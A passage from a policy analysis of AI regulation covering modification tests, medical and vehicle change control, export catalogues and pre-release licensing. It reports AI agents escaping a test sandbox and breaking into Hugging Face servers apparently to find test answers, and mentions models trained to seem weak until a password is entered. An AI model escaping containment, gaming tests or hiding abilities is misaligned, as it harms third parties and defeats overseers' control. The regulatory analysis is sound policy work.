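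Modifications can also cause harm by accident. Hacker and Holweg cite research on "emergent misalignment", in which a small amount of fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour significantly and unexpectedly. They argue that no formal measure, including dataset size or the number of parameters changed, can identify which modifications are harmless.

One proposal would keep the compute threshold but add "consequence scanning", a short structured review of what could go wrong. A modifier would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or if the review found major new risks. A company that connects a model to its ordinary document archive would remain a user, while one that connects the same model to a nuclear regulator's files might become a provider. A firm that fine-tuned a powerful model on hate speech would also become a provider, even though it might use very little compute. The firm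 would have systemic-risk duties only if its change affected systemic risks.

This test tracks danger better than a compute threshold alone, but it is harder to apply. Small firms would have to judge risks that specialists dispute, and a firm that intends harm would be unlikely to report itself. The test would still give an authority grounds to act against such a firm afterwards, which the one-third test does not. Its legal basis is less secure, because Hacker and Holweg reach their result partly by analogy with the rules for high-risk systems.

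Another possibility is to measure the change in behaviour directly. Pacchiardi and colleagues would score the original and altered models in four broad areas of ability and add up the sizes of the differences. If the original scored 4.0, 3.5, 3.0 and 4.2 and the altered version 4.1, 3.4, 3.9 and 4.2, the distance between them would be 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.9 + 0 = 1.1. The altered version would count as a new model if this distance exceeded a threshold, which they leave policymakers to set.

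They also consider comparing the two models' answers question by question. The measure corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose each model gets 80 percent of a set of four-option questions right, and they choose the same option 90 percent of the time. Two unrelated models of that accuracy would agree on about 65 percent of the questions, so the similarity is (0.90 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or about 0.71. Identical models that assigned all probability to one option on every question would score 1, and unrelated models would score about 0.

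Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the ability scores because general-purpose models are defined by their breadth, but for safety that preference looks mistaken. A model may keep exactly the same abilities after someone removes its refusals, so its distance from the original would be close to zero. The researchers acknowledge that a model's propensities (what it tends to do) can change while its abilities stay the same, and they suggest adding propensities to the profile in future work. Comparing answers to hazardous requests would detect such a change sooner, but that measure works best on multiple-choice questions and would first need adapting.

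### "Substantial modification" in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, instead defines a "substantial modification" of a frontier model as a significant change in how the model "is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are releasing weights, adding a feature and enabling a new way to fine-tune the model. The developer must publish a report before or when it deploys such a change, as it must for a new model. The report covers the model's intended use, any restrictions on it, the developer's risk assessments and their results. A violation can cost up to $1 million a day.

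The definition covers changes such as releasing weights or connecting tools, which fall outside the one-third test because they take no training compute. Listing new ways to fine-tune is especially useful. A developer that lets customers retrain its model must consider beforehand what they might do with it, so regulators do not have to find each customer afterwards.

The bill is weaker on changes to the model itself. A developer could replace the weights behind an existing service with a much more capable version without changing the interface, features or customers. In ordinary language, the developer would not have changed how it deploys the model. It would have to report the change only if the replacement counted as a "new" frontier model, and the bill does not define "new".

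The bill also uses "substantial modification" in two senses. In the definition of a frontier model, the phrase refers to further training that counts towards the 10²⁶ operations, whereas the formal definition concerns deployment. It is also unclear what happens when a second firm slightly fine-tunes an open model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The total includes the original training run, so a literal reader could conclude that the second firm has trained a frontier model and become a frontier developer by using a few hundred chip-hours. A court might well count only the second firm's own compute, but the drafters should settle the question.

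| Change | EU guidelines | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer trains its own model further | Same model; existing duties continue | New report if the result is "new" |
| Another firm fine-tunes the model | That firm becomes a provider above a third of the original compute | Unclear |
| Developer adds tools | Same model; existing duties continue | New report if the change requires a risk assessment |
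| Developer releases the weights | Same model; existing duties continue | New report if the change requires a risk assessment |

A Commerce Department official would have 180 days after the bill became law to issue criteria for substantial modifications. Until then the test would be partly circular, because a change is substantial if it requires a risk assessment, and the developer must decide when one is required. Large developers would also have to describe in their safety frameworks how they make that decision. The criteria could remove most of this difficulty by counting any significant gain in a listed hazardous ability as a substantial modification, though the official would have to fit that into a definition about deployment.

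### Change control plans for medical software

Medical regulators faced a similar problem with software that improves as its maker retrains it on new cases. If each new version needed its own authorisation, hospitals would use worse software for longer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets a manufacturer get authorisation for some future changes when it first applies to sell a device. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how this works.

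1. The manufacturer writes a plan with three parts: a description of the changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects.
2. It submits the plan with its application, and the FDA reviews the plan and the device together.
3. If the FDA agrees, the plan becomes part of the device's authorised description.
4. The manufacturer later makes a listed change, following the plan's steps for data, training, testing, labelling and security.
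5. If the new version meets the plan's criteria, the manufacturer can release it without another application.

Suppose a program detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its maker might plan to retrain it on images from two new types of scanner, and promise to release the result only if it still found at least 95 percent of the cases in a fixed test set. The plan would not cover a retrained version that found 93 percent. The maker would also need a new application to make the program detect tumours.

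According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the manufacturer must make the updates exactly as the plan specifies. The guidance text, as reproduced by the medical-software consultancy Innolitics, calls for a detailed description of the "specific, planned device modifications". In their summary of the guidance, the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note that it also explains when a change still needs a new application.

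The EU has a similar exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes that the provider determined in advance and covered in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

### Software updates for vehicles

Carmakers now send software updates to vehicles already on the road, sometimes changing how the vehicles steer or brake. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021 and applied in the EU, Japan and elsewhere, governs these updates but does not require manufacturers to predict them.

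1. An approval authority examines the manufacturer's system for managing updates, including how it records software versions, identifies the vehicles affected and checks whether one component depends on another. A certificate for the system lasts at most three years.
2. The manufacturer gives the software behind each approved function an identification number. For steering, which falls under UN Regulation No. 79, this is the R79SWIN. An inspector can read the number from the vehicle or check the software version against the manufacturer's declaration.
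3. Before each update, the manufacturer determines whether it would affect an approved system, add or alter a function, or affect anything else needed for safe driving. It records the answers.
4. If the update does not affect the approval, the manufacturer can send it without asking. If it does, the manufacturer must obtain an extension or a new approval, and the identification number changes.
5. For an update sent over the air, the vehicle must have enough power to complete it. If the update fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

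A carmaker would normally release a new map for the navigation screen immediately, but it might have to wait for the authority's approval before releasing steering software that changes how the car keeps its lane.

### Whether either tool suits general-purpose models

A developer's change control plan could cover some routine changes to a general-purpose model, such as quantising it to 8 bits, adding languages and updating its filters, with tests for each. Pacchiardi and colleagues outline an experiment that would help with quantisation. Researchers would quantise several models to 8, 6 and 4 bits, measure how much each model's abilities changed, and set a limit if the number of bits reliably predicted the change.

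The plan works much less well for the changes that matter most. A developer that uses reinforcement learning to make a model better at programming can describe the training, but cannot list every other ability that will improve. One solution would be to limit in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can do this and doubt that one will appear soon.

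A developer could instead promise to run the same tests after any update and release the new version only if it passed. This condition would be useful, but unlike the FDA's scheme, it would not limit which changes the developer could make. The regulator would in effect approve unknown future models based on the tests, which are much less complete for a general-purpose model than for a program that looks for collapsed lungs.

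Even a planned change to a single-purpose program can cause problems in other systems that use its output. CERRE describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and two others use that score to suggest doses of anaesthetic and to set alarms on the ward. The first system's maker recalibrates it under a change control plan, and its scores for elderly patients become more accurate. The other two systems then receive scores outside the range their makers tested, and the alarms may work less well although nobody has changed them. A general-purpose model can have thousands of products built on it, and its developer cannot test them all. The developer can give the products' makers notice and keep the old version available while they run their own tests.

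The vehicle rules transfer better because they do not depend on a forecast. An authority could certify how a developer tests updates, records versions and decides which changes need outside review. Each version could carry an identification number that customers and inspectors could read, so that a hospital or court could tell which version produced an answer. A developer that offers its model through an API could also restore the previous version if something went wrong.

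The manufacturer's check before each update is hard to apply to AI models. A car has a list of approved functions, each with its own standard, and engineers can often show that new steering software does not affect the headlights. A general-purpose model has no such list, and training that changes its weights can affect any of its abilities. An authority would have to supply a substitute, such as limits on the help a model may give with cyberattacks or biological weapons and on how easily users can bypass its safeguards. After any change to the weights, the developer would test the model against all of these limits. After adding a tool or loosening a filter, it could run only the tests whose results might change, provided it could explain why the others were irrelevant.

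This would improve on both existing approaches. The EU requires continuous assessment of models with systemic risk but has no simple rule for when an update needs an outsider's attention. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to describe how they identify substantial modifications, and an auditor would check that they follow the description. However, no authority would have to approve the description first.

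Neither tool controls what people do with a model after downloading it. UN Regulation No. 156 binds the manufacturer, and someone who reprograms an engine in a garage is working outside the manufacturer's certified process. Traffic police and roadworthiness inspectors can still find the car, but a modified copy of a model may run unnoticed on a private computer, and the developer cannot restore that copy to an earlier version. Tests of how easily others could weaken an open-weight model's safeguards therefore have to take place before release, and testers should fine-tune the model themselves rather than test only the version the developer intends to publish.

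## Catalogues of controlled uses and technologies

A law can also name in advance the things it controls. A catalogue is an official list of uses, technologies or models, with a procedure for changing it. A company checks whether its product or planned deal matches an entry, instead of asking whether the product has "significant generality".

Anyone drafting a catalogue must decide what each entry describes, how to test whether something matches it, who may change the list and how quickly, and what happens when something matches. The consequences vary widely. Under the EU's list of high-risk uses, a match gives the provider duties, and the provider mostly checks its own compliance. If an item matches an entry on an export list, the exporter may have to wait for a licence or may be banned from exporting it.

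| Catalogue | What an entry describes | Who can change it | What follows from a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III of the EU AI Act | A use, such as ranking job applicants | The Commission, within limits | Duties for high-risk systems |
| US Commerce Control List | Equipment, materials, software or technology | The Commerce Department | A licence for some or all destinations |
| China's export catalogue | A technology | The commerce and science ministries | A ban or a licence |
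| Chinese scholars' "negative list" | An AI activity | A national authority | A licence, with only a filing for everything else |

An authority could also list models by name, as the Commission does when it designates one. Such a list makes clear which models it covers, but someone has to study each model before it is added, and every successor needs a new entry. Lists of uses and technologies can cover products that do not exist yet, but they lead to disputes about what an entry means.

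### The EU's list of uses

Annex III covers eight areas. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* lists biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement among them. Each area contains narrower uses. The Commission must review the list every year and can add a use by delegated act, but only if the use falls within the eight areas and poses at least as much risk as those already listed. A chatbot that makes lonely people dependent on it arguably falls outside all eight, so Parliament and the member states would have to amend the Act to include it. The Commission can remove a use only if it finds that the use no longer poses significant risks and that removal would not lower overall protection.

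The list has been slow to take effect. The Commission proposed the first version in April 2021, and the duties attached to it now start on 2 December 2027. The guidelines explaining the entries were due by 2 February 2026 (Bollard, King and colleagues, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, 2026), but the Commission published only a draft, in May.

The draft is quite precise about single-purpose tools. Mayer Brown cites some of its recruitment examples. A tool that writes a job description from qualifications a person has chosen may be exempt, but one that decides the qualifications is high-risk. A tool that checks an advertisement for discriminatory wording is not high-risk.

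A general-purpose chatbot can screen job applicants, mark exams and assess asylum claims in one conversation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) deal with such products according to how the provider describes them.

1. The company checks that it is supplying an AI system. The assistant is one, although the model inside it is not.
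2. It reads its instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, advertising and technical documents together, because these determine the intended purpose.
3. If they present the assistant as suitable for general use and do not consistently exclude the listed uses, the Commission treats those uses as intended, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The assistant is then high-risk.
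4. If the terms of service forbid screening applicants but an advertisement promotes the assistant for ranking CVs, the exclusion fails.
5. If the exclusion is clear and consistent everywhere, the assistant escapes the category. A customer that then repurposes it to rank applicants changes the intended purpose and takes on the provider's duties.

The Act has an exception for systems that only prepare for a human decision, provided that the supplier registers them. This exception will seldom cover a general assistant. According to Mayer Brown, a specific recommendation counts as decisive rather than preparatory under the draft, and Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, adds that involving a person does not remove high-risk status.

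The draft makes it harder to avoid the rules with one line in the terms of service, but the assistant's classification still depends on documents that its provider writes. Two firms could sell identical assistants, and one could have duties in all eight areas while the other had none. A cautious provider will exclude everything, which moves the duties to customers such as a small recruitment agency that cannot examine how the model was trained. The draft also says that foreseeable misuse lies outside a system's intended purpose, yet it uses foreseeability to enlarge that purpose when the provider has set no limits. The Court of Justice could reject that use of foreseeability, since the guidelines are not binding.

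### Export-control numbers

Export catalogues describe the item being exported, so they depend less on what the seller says about its use. The American list gives each entry an export control classification number. In 4E091, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology (A would be equipment and D software), and the last three digits identify the entry. An exporter finds the number that matches its item, reads the reasons for control, checks them against a chart of countries and looks for an exception before applying for a licence. The EU's list of goods with both civilian and military uses has similar numbering, so companies in different countries can often find an item under the same code.

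The Biden administration created export control entry 4E091 in January 2025 for the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The entry was part of a wider rule on AI exports. Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New US Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) describes the rule as requiring a licence for exports to any country but treating some countries more leniently. Published weights were exempt. The Trump administration abandoned the rule four months later. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) calls the entry rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing the rule. The difference could matter to exporters, because a government can start enforcing an existing rule without writing a new one.

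Remote access is harder to fit into an export list than a file of weights. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that using software over the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the department control remote access. In June 2026 the department nevertheless demanded licences for access to two named Claude models, through a letter to Anthropic rather than an entry in the list. 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a Shenzhen trade bulletin, recorded that the order had been withdrawn by 6 July.

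Mayer Brown suggests that the department could instead use 0Y521, a holding category for items that deserve control but have no entry. The Y stands for whichever letter fits the item. The department can list an item there without first agreeing a permanent entry, but the classification lapses after a year unless the department renews it or moves the item to an ordinary entry. In January 2020 it used the category for software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images. If it published an entry for frontier models, every developer would at least know which technical features concern the government, not only the companies that receive letters.

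### China's draft of October 2026

China's export catalogue would cover AI on a much larger scale under changes that two ministries proposed on 16 October 2026. Of the 40 new entries, 23 concern AI. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, counts six AI technologies that would be banned from export and 17 that would need a licence. Comments closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the list as a proposal on 3 December.

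Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists the technologies subject to China's export bans and licence requirements. The bans cover AI that generates malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure, high-performance agents for defence and similarly sensitive settings, and models trained on China's "core data" and offered as services. The licence requirements cover tools for finding software flaws, several kinds of chip design, and methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips.

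For large models, a licence requirement applies to "core technologies", including weights, source code and architecture, if the model meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export

The first test has no practical effect yet. ChinaTalk cites estimates by Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. The parameter test already covers four models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0.

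Chinese developers often build mixture-of-experts models, which take little compute to train for their size. Training a model with 2.1 trillion parameters, of which it uses 50 billion per token, on 30 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the compute threshold. Its total parameter count better indicates how it ranks among Chinese models. But ChinaTalk warns that the number of parameters is a design choice. A developer could stop at 1.95 trillion without making the model much less capable.

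The ranking test might still cover that model. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has only 1.6 trillion parameters, in the top ten. The ranking test is also the vaguest of the tests, because the draft names no ranking body. It accepts rankings for overall performance, specialised abilities, number of calls worldwide, safety, training efficiency "or others", so a modest model could need an export licence because it ranks highly for safety.

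Under a separate entry, a model that a company offers as a service needs a licence if the company trained it on "important data", which China's internet regulator defines broadly as data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the entry excludes a model if important data made up no more than 0.1 percent of its training data (20 billion tokens in a set of 20 trillion) and the developer meets conditions on security, on outputs not reproducing the data, and on the model's contribution to core research in the field. The test applies regardless of the model's capabilities, and the company may have to trace data it collected years earlier.

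### Four ways to take a model abroad

Under the draft, the same restricted model can face different rules depending on how a foreign customer gets it.

| Delivery | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Access from China through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| Weights handed to a foreign customer | Licence needed |
| Model installed on the company's own cloud abroad | Within the controls, but an automatic licence may be available |
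| Lightweight version on a customer's device | Outside the controls |

According to 谢 and 黄's (2026) report for the state news agency Xinhua, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, the commerce ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to a place outside it. This suits a policy of keeping valuable technology at home, because a customer who sends questions to a server in China never receives the weights. It is less suited to preventing misuse, which the ministry also gives as a reason, because a foreign criminal can ask an API for help with an attack without moving any technology. The scope of the exclusion for devices is also unclear. Jincheng Tongda & Neal note that the ministry has not fully defined "lightweight", and a compressed copy of a leading model may keep much of its ability.

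Technology already in the public domain is exempt, but a developer's weights are not yet public before an open-source release. The ministry therefore treats open-sourcing restricted technology separately and offers an automatic licence, which lets an exporter proceed almost as soon as it reports. After publication, the public-domain exemption applies. Akin lists these automatic licences only for the restricted entries, so a developer could not count on one for publishing a banned technology. According to ChinaTalk, companies have an incentive to rush to release large models before the final rule.

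The ministries also required exporters to register transfers of all the listed technologies immediately, before the list takes effect. Exporters must register if they sell the technology abroad, license it for use abroad or pass control of it to a foreign owner. ChinaTalk connects the condition on foreign control with Manus, a Chinese-founded agent company whose sale to Meta the Chinese authorities reversed. Registration does not seem to have delayed releases so far. State media said within a week that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then open-sourced models and licensed them abroad, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

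### The "negative list" in Chinese draft laws

The export catalogue controls only what leaves China. In August 2023, a team based at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed a similar list for AI within the country as part of a model AI law, and developed it in a later version. A national authority would publish a "negative list" of AI activities that require a licence. Anyone carrying out other AI activities would only have to file details with the authority. The term comes from Chinese investment rules, under which anything off the list is generally open to all, so the AI version is stricter.

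Controlling only listed activities could let officials spend their time on a few dangerous ones. However, the list would have to describe those activities, which is as difficult for general-purpose models as it is in Annex III. If the list includes "medical diagnosis", a general chatbot either needs a licence or has to refuse medical questions. An entry for "training a model above a certain size" would in effect be a compute threshold.

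Zhejiang University published the newest scholars' draft of an AI law in October 2026. Scholars interviewed for 财新网's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) said the draft responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many procedures before launch. Such complaints would obviously apply to a universal filing duty, even if the list of items requiring a licence stayed short.

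The state has not adopted the idea. 法治日报's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) reports that the State Council's 2026 plan calls for faster work on a comprehensive AI law, while the national legislature's plan keeps it at the research and drafting stage. In the fuller text of the same interview, 法治日报's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences says China is making rules for particular fields first and a single law later. He would move existing rules on algorithm filing and safety assessment into higher-level legislation.

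The closest official counterpart to the scholars' proposal is a list in draft ethics rules of August 2025, which Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* describes. Researchers working on listed technologies would need a second ethics review, by outside experts, after the first. The list covers certain systems that merge humans with machines, steer public opinion or make highly autonomous decisions, and officials can change it as needed. Like the scholars' proposal, the draft rules have two tiers, but an ethics review is much less demanding than a state licence.

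### What a list does well and badly

A good entry is easy to apply. A customs lawyer can check a parameter count against a limit of two trillion in a minute, while a test of dangerous abilities may take weeks and require specialist staff. Governments can also copy entries from one another. The figure of 10²⁶ operations appears in Biden's 2023 order, the abandoned American entry, California's SB 53 and now China's draft, and the commerce ministry said it had drawn on international practice. But the figure's coverage differs by country, since it applies to some American models and, for now, to no released Chinese one.

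China has revised its export catalogue slowly at some times and very fast at others. Covington's *China Revises Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023) records an update in August 2020, a draft revision in December 2022 and a final text a year later, which cut the list from 164 items to 134. The 2020 update came three weeks after President Trump's order against TikTok, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*. It added "artificial intelligence interactive interface technology", a term that would cover almost any chatbot. The 2022 draft proposed limiting the entry to Chinese and minority languages. In the same revision, officials narrowed an entry on laser sensors for cars by adding figures for power, range and accuracy, as Hogan Lovells' *2024-2025 Global AI Trends Guide* shows.

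In these cases the ministries listed or proposed broad entries, then took a year or more to make them precise. Meanwhile, a company that reads an entry literally may give up harmless business, and officials can choose whom to pursue.

Entries with precise figures can also be too broad. Under the 2026 draft, an agent technology is restricted if it can use at least 200 outside tools, picks the right one at least 90 percent of the time and succeeds equally often when it combines three or more kinds. An office assistant connected to a large company's software could meet that description. 荣 expects that agent products from Tencent, Alibaba and others might need licences to be installed abroad, and that the entry on decision-making could cover the engines behind game-playing AI. That entry applies to systems that react fast, control at least ten units and play better than 90 percent of humans,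 as programs for *StarCraft II* have long done. The games themselves would remain free to export.

Numerical thresholds also become outdated. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that in September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. If its rivals follow, the two-trillion-parameter threshold will soon cover most leading Chinese models instead of four. Compute thresholds tend to cover too little as they become outdated, so officials who use both kinds need to revise them separately.

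### Provisional entries and expiry dates

China's Ministry of Commerce has promised to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue promptly, according to IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). A promise is weaker than a sunset clause, under which an entry expires on a set date unless officials renew it and give reasons. The ranking test in China's draft has a similar effect without official action, because a model leaves the top ten when ten better ones appear, even though it may still be just as useful to an attacker.

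Expiry dates suit technical thresholds better than uses. A threshold of two trillion parameters may mean little in three years, but ranking job applicants will still affect people's lives just as much. For a list like Annex III, the annual review is enough, as long as the Commission publishes its reasons for leaving entries unchanged.

Fast provisional listing would address the opposite problem, a new danger that has no entry. The 0Y521 category is a good model because its listings are quick and temporary. China's interim registration is even quicker, since exporters only have to file a form and don't have to wait, but it has no fixed end date, and exporters must judge for themselves whether a draft entry covers them. A better arrangement would impose a narrow provisional entry immediately, collect comments and export data while it was in force, and let it lapse after a year if the agency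 had not written a permanent one.

The main danger of automatic expiry is that an agency misses a renewal deadline. For most goods, it can restore the lapsed entry a month later with little harm. For model weights, a single lawful export during that month could put the file permanently beyond the agency's control. An entry for weights should therefore stay in force while a renewal is pending, with a short final deadline to stop the agency from delaying indefinitely.

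## Mandatory authorisation before development or release

A developer can learn from a catalogue entry that it needs official consent. The law must then specify how the developer applies, what it has to prove and what happens if officials refuse.

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid form of a common strep-throat drug after testing only its flavour, appearance and smell. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year the US Congress required drug companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. *Certified Safe* (2024) begins with this case and proposes a similar procedure for frontier models.

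In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that his company supported licensing with risk assessments before release. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, wrote in *Frontier AI Regulation* that a law could require a licence to release a frontier model, a licence to develop one, or both. They thought licensing was justified only for the most dangerous activities and might be too burdensome for developers of the models that existed then.

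### A licensing procedure from start to finish

*Certified Safe* proposes requiring approval from a hypothetical Federal AI Administration both before a model is trained and before it is released. The proposal draws mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft.

1. The trigger is planned compute. A developer that expects to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP must report it, and officials may also take in a slightly smaller model or one with an unusual design.
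2. The developer applies for permission to train. It describes the model, the data, the planned form of release, its safety measures and the security of its data centres. It also forecasts the model's test scores at several points during training.
3. A board of officials and independent experts checks the forecasts and the security measures before it authorises training.
4. While training runs, officials draw up the requirements that the finished model must meet, and the developer plans experiments to test each one.
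5. After training, the developer carries out the experiments. Testers try to draw out the model's worst behaviour with the methods that would be open to users after release.
6. Officials review the evidence. They have full access to the model, repeat a sample of the experiments and can add tests of their own.
7. If the model meets every requirement, the board approves it and issues a card that sets the conditions of release. These can include emergency shutdown procedures and outside monitoring. Any release that the card does not cover is illegal.
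8. After release, the developer reports incidents and helps officials retest the model with the latest methods. Officials also inspect its sites, and can fine the developer or suspend or revoke the approval.

Officials can check a model's progress against the forecasts during training. Suppose a developer predicts that its half-trained model will score between 60 and 65 percent on a test, and the model scores 80. The developer must then revise its later forecasts and, if it now expects a much more capable model, tighten security. The board can order a pause in an extreme case, such as when a model matches the world's best model a third of the way through training. Developers have a reason to forecast accurately, because forecasting too high means paying for security they don't need and forecasting too low risks a pause.

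Aviation rules show how precise a requirement can be. An aircraft's emergency lights, for example, must work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. Officials also add special conditions for unusual designs, such as the 32 they set for the Airbus A380. Similarly, if training revealed that a language model could browse the internet by itself, officials might add a condition that it reliably obey the notices that websites post for automated visitors.

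A developer whose model fails a requirement can offer more evidence, retrain the model or ask for a narrower release. Retraining means repeating many of the tests, so a narrower release will often be cheaper. The board in effect approves a model for a stated setting, such as an API for business customers. This partly supplies the intended purpose that general-purpose models lack, and makes the regulated object easier to test.

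Developers might also cheat. Volkswagen fitted 11 million cars with devices that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests, and regulators learned the truth from an employee who disobeyed supervisors. A developer could similarly train a model to seem weak until someone enters a password, or win approval for one model and release another. *Certified Safe* suggests protecting and rewarding whistleblowers, and keeping secret which experiments officials will repeat. It still rates the secret use of unapproved models among the hardest problems.

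The five phases of the design include no appeal. A refusal could cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars, so a statute would need one, perhaps to a small tribunal with technical members and a deadline of a few weeks. The model should stay unreleased during the appeal because published weights cannot be recalled. The statute must also cover cases where officials miss their own deadline. The 1938 drug law gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse a drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. If a missed deadline counts as approval, an overworked agency will approve models it has not examined, but if it counts as refusal, the agency can block a model without giving reasons. Letting the developer go to the tribunal once the deadline passes would avoid both results.

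*Certified Safe* also proposes monitoring instead of regular renewal, because newer models soon replace old ones. That seems too lax for a model that stays in use for years while other people develop better tools to attach to it. A fixed two-year term would require another review. Routine updates within that term could follow a change control plan that officials approved with the original application.

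### Before training or before release

A release licence would work much like drug approval, which companies need before they sell a drug widely. It would not affect what a company does with a model before release.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their refusals for the purpose. AI agents running on the models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) first attributed the break-in to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model". A week later, it said the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. The prototype did most of the damage, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

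Constantin reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. Axios reports in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but could not at first tell which model was responsible.

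OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but the staff on call let the evaluation continue. The company rebuilt an affected system in early July and resumed testing. It discovered the wider intrusion only after a security alert on 19 July.

A release licence would not have applied to the prototype, because OpenAI had no plans to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, but OpenAI was running it with weaker safeguards than the public version had, so approval of the public version would not have covered the configuration in use. Constantin adds that Europe's reporting rules may not apply to the prototype either.

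A second gap is theft, which can happen as soon as training ends. Anyone who steals a model's weights gets most of what the developer paid for. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggest that a development licence could require adequate security and a risk assessment before training begins.

But an authority that licenses development must judge a model that does not yet exist. Before training, officials could have read the OpenAI prototype's design, planned size and forecast scores, but none of these would have revealed the behaviour that caused the trouble. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing its computer systems became more common during one of the training runs behind the prototype, and that training sometimes rewarded them.

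But officials could have asked whether the test environment was properly sealed, who had to stop a run if an agent reached the internet, and how soon the authority would be told. If the answers had been good, the matter might have ended with the observation in late May. A development licence should therefore mainly cover security and containment, which officials can inspect in advance, and leave the finished model's behaviour to the release decision.

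Neither licence fully covers the months between training and release, when staff use and test the model. Anderljung and colleagues note that this period blurs the line between development and deployment, and they offer two precedents. American experimental aircraft need a special certificate before test flights and must operate under restrictions. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, most people who possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens must register, undergo security assessments and accept inspections.

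The pathogen rules are a better precedent for regulating OpenAI's prototype, because they apply to possession even if the laboratory doesn't plan to sell anything. An AI law could require consent before a company first runs a highly capable model with reduced safeguards. It would need a criterion other than the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it and a dangerous prototype could too.

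### From licences to compulsory tests

In September 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers of advanced models to hold licences, conditional on testing before release and reporting incidents. Most legislators chose milder rules. The EU requires notification, and the American states require developers to publish safety information and report incidents. China's filing regime and the US government's 2026 demand for export licences came closer to authorisation.

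Hawley and Blumenthal moved from proposing licences to proposing compulsory tests. They introduced their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, 2025). AGORA's entry, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, is based on a copy from February 2026, when the bill was still a proposal.

Under the bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and weights. Releasing a covered model without complying, even as a free download, would cost at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress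 renewed it.

The department would try to break each model's safeguards and give the developer a report on the risks. It would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, possibly including licensing, and would update the plan every year. If the tests suggested that superintelligence was likely, the department would have to draw up options that could include nationalisation.

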